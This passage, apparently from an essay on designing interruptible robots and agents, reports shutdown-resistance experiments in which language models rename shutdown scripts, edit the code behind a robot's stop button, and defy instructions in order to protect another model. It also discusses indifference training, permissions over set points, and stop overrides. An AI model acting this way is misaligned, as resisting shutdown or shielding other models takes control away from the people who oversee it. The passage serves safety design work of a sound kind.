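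The agents could resist because the shutdown ran through software they could change. In some trials, Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the same weakness in a robot dog whose language model was assigned to patrol a room. In 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model saw a person press a red shutdown button and acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by editing the code behind the button. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it in simulation. If the button had cut the power directly, the model would have had no code to edit.

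An attempt to stop an agent can also fail if another model has to carry it out. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes tests in which researchers gave seven models work that would shut down another model, and reports that models defied their instructions in order to protect it.

Thorstad thinks that such results are weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues used a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from one model. He also argues that an agent that cares about what people want should take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm, and so become more willing to stop. The invented delivery robot can't respond this way, because its stop drive is fixed at 0.6. These are fair objections to sweeping conclusions, but a hospital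 needs its robots to stop in ordinary situations too, and the tests show that wording alone can determine whether an agent stops.

#### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Designers can also try to remove the motive for resisting interruption. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learned to make each possible length about equally likely and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

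Thorstad objects that making an agent indifferent to the length of its run sacrifices performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 10, the indifferent agent averages 5.5, while an ordinary agent earns 10 by prolonging its run. The loss grows as the long run becomes more valuable, though with two possible lengths the indifferent agent always gets at least half as much as the ordinary one.

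Making a robot indifferent to how long it runs would also conflict with giving it a drive to charge, because it would have no reason to recharge before its battery died. Its designer would have to make it indifferent to being stopped by people but not to running out of power.

### Who may change the set points

Changing a robot's set points can alter its behaviour as much as pressing its stop button. If stopping is only a drive, the change can also affect whether the button works. Suppose a technician doubles the example robot's weight on charging so that it recharges earlier. The robot will then ignore the stop button below 70% charge instead of 40%. Rules about who may change set points should therefore also cover weights, exponents and latch thresholds.

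A hospital might let any nurse stop a robot, let the logistics manager move its charging set point between 80% and 100%, and let only the manufacturer change the distance it keeps from patients. Orseau and Armstrong similarly say that interruptions should work only in ways the designers specify, such as through a digitally signed message. The robot could ask for a new set point but should not be able to set one itself, since Metoyer's agents did badly at their task once they could reset their own needs.

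Permissions of this kind don't protect the measurements behind a need. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, a user who has no permission to change anything can still strengthen the drive to give care by pretending to be distressed.

The design also limits how quickly the agent's motivational state can change. Each turn, the state moves only part of the way toward its new value. If it moves a tenth of the remaining distance each turn, and an operator's correction goes through the same mechanism, the correction is only about half complete after seven turns. That delay may be acceptable for a small adjustment to the agent's style, but a command to stop has to bypass the mechanism.

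#### Combining drives with an override

A robot can have both graded drives and an override because they work at different stages. The drives rank the available actions, and the override replaces the top-ranked action when someone gives the command. Nurses then don't have to intervene each time the robot weighs an urgent parcel against a low battery. The designer also doesn't have to guess how strong a stop drive must be to outweigh every combination of needs.

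The override can let the robot move somewhere safe before it stops. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the agent follows a separate policy during an interruption, which might first move it away from a cliff. A delivery robot could pull over to the wall to avoid blocking a bed, as long as that manoeuvre doesn't depend on its drives. If it is about to hit someone, it should cut its motors immediately.

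An agent's drives can change while it is stopped, which can affect what it does when released. If staff hold a robot until its battery falls from 45% to 30%, its drive to charge rises from 0.55 to 0.70, so it may then head for the charger instead of resuming its delivery. A display that kept updating during the stop would let staff anticipate this and send another robot for the parcel.
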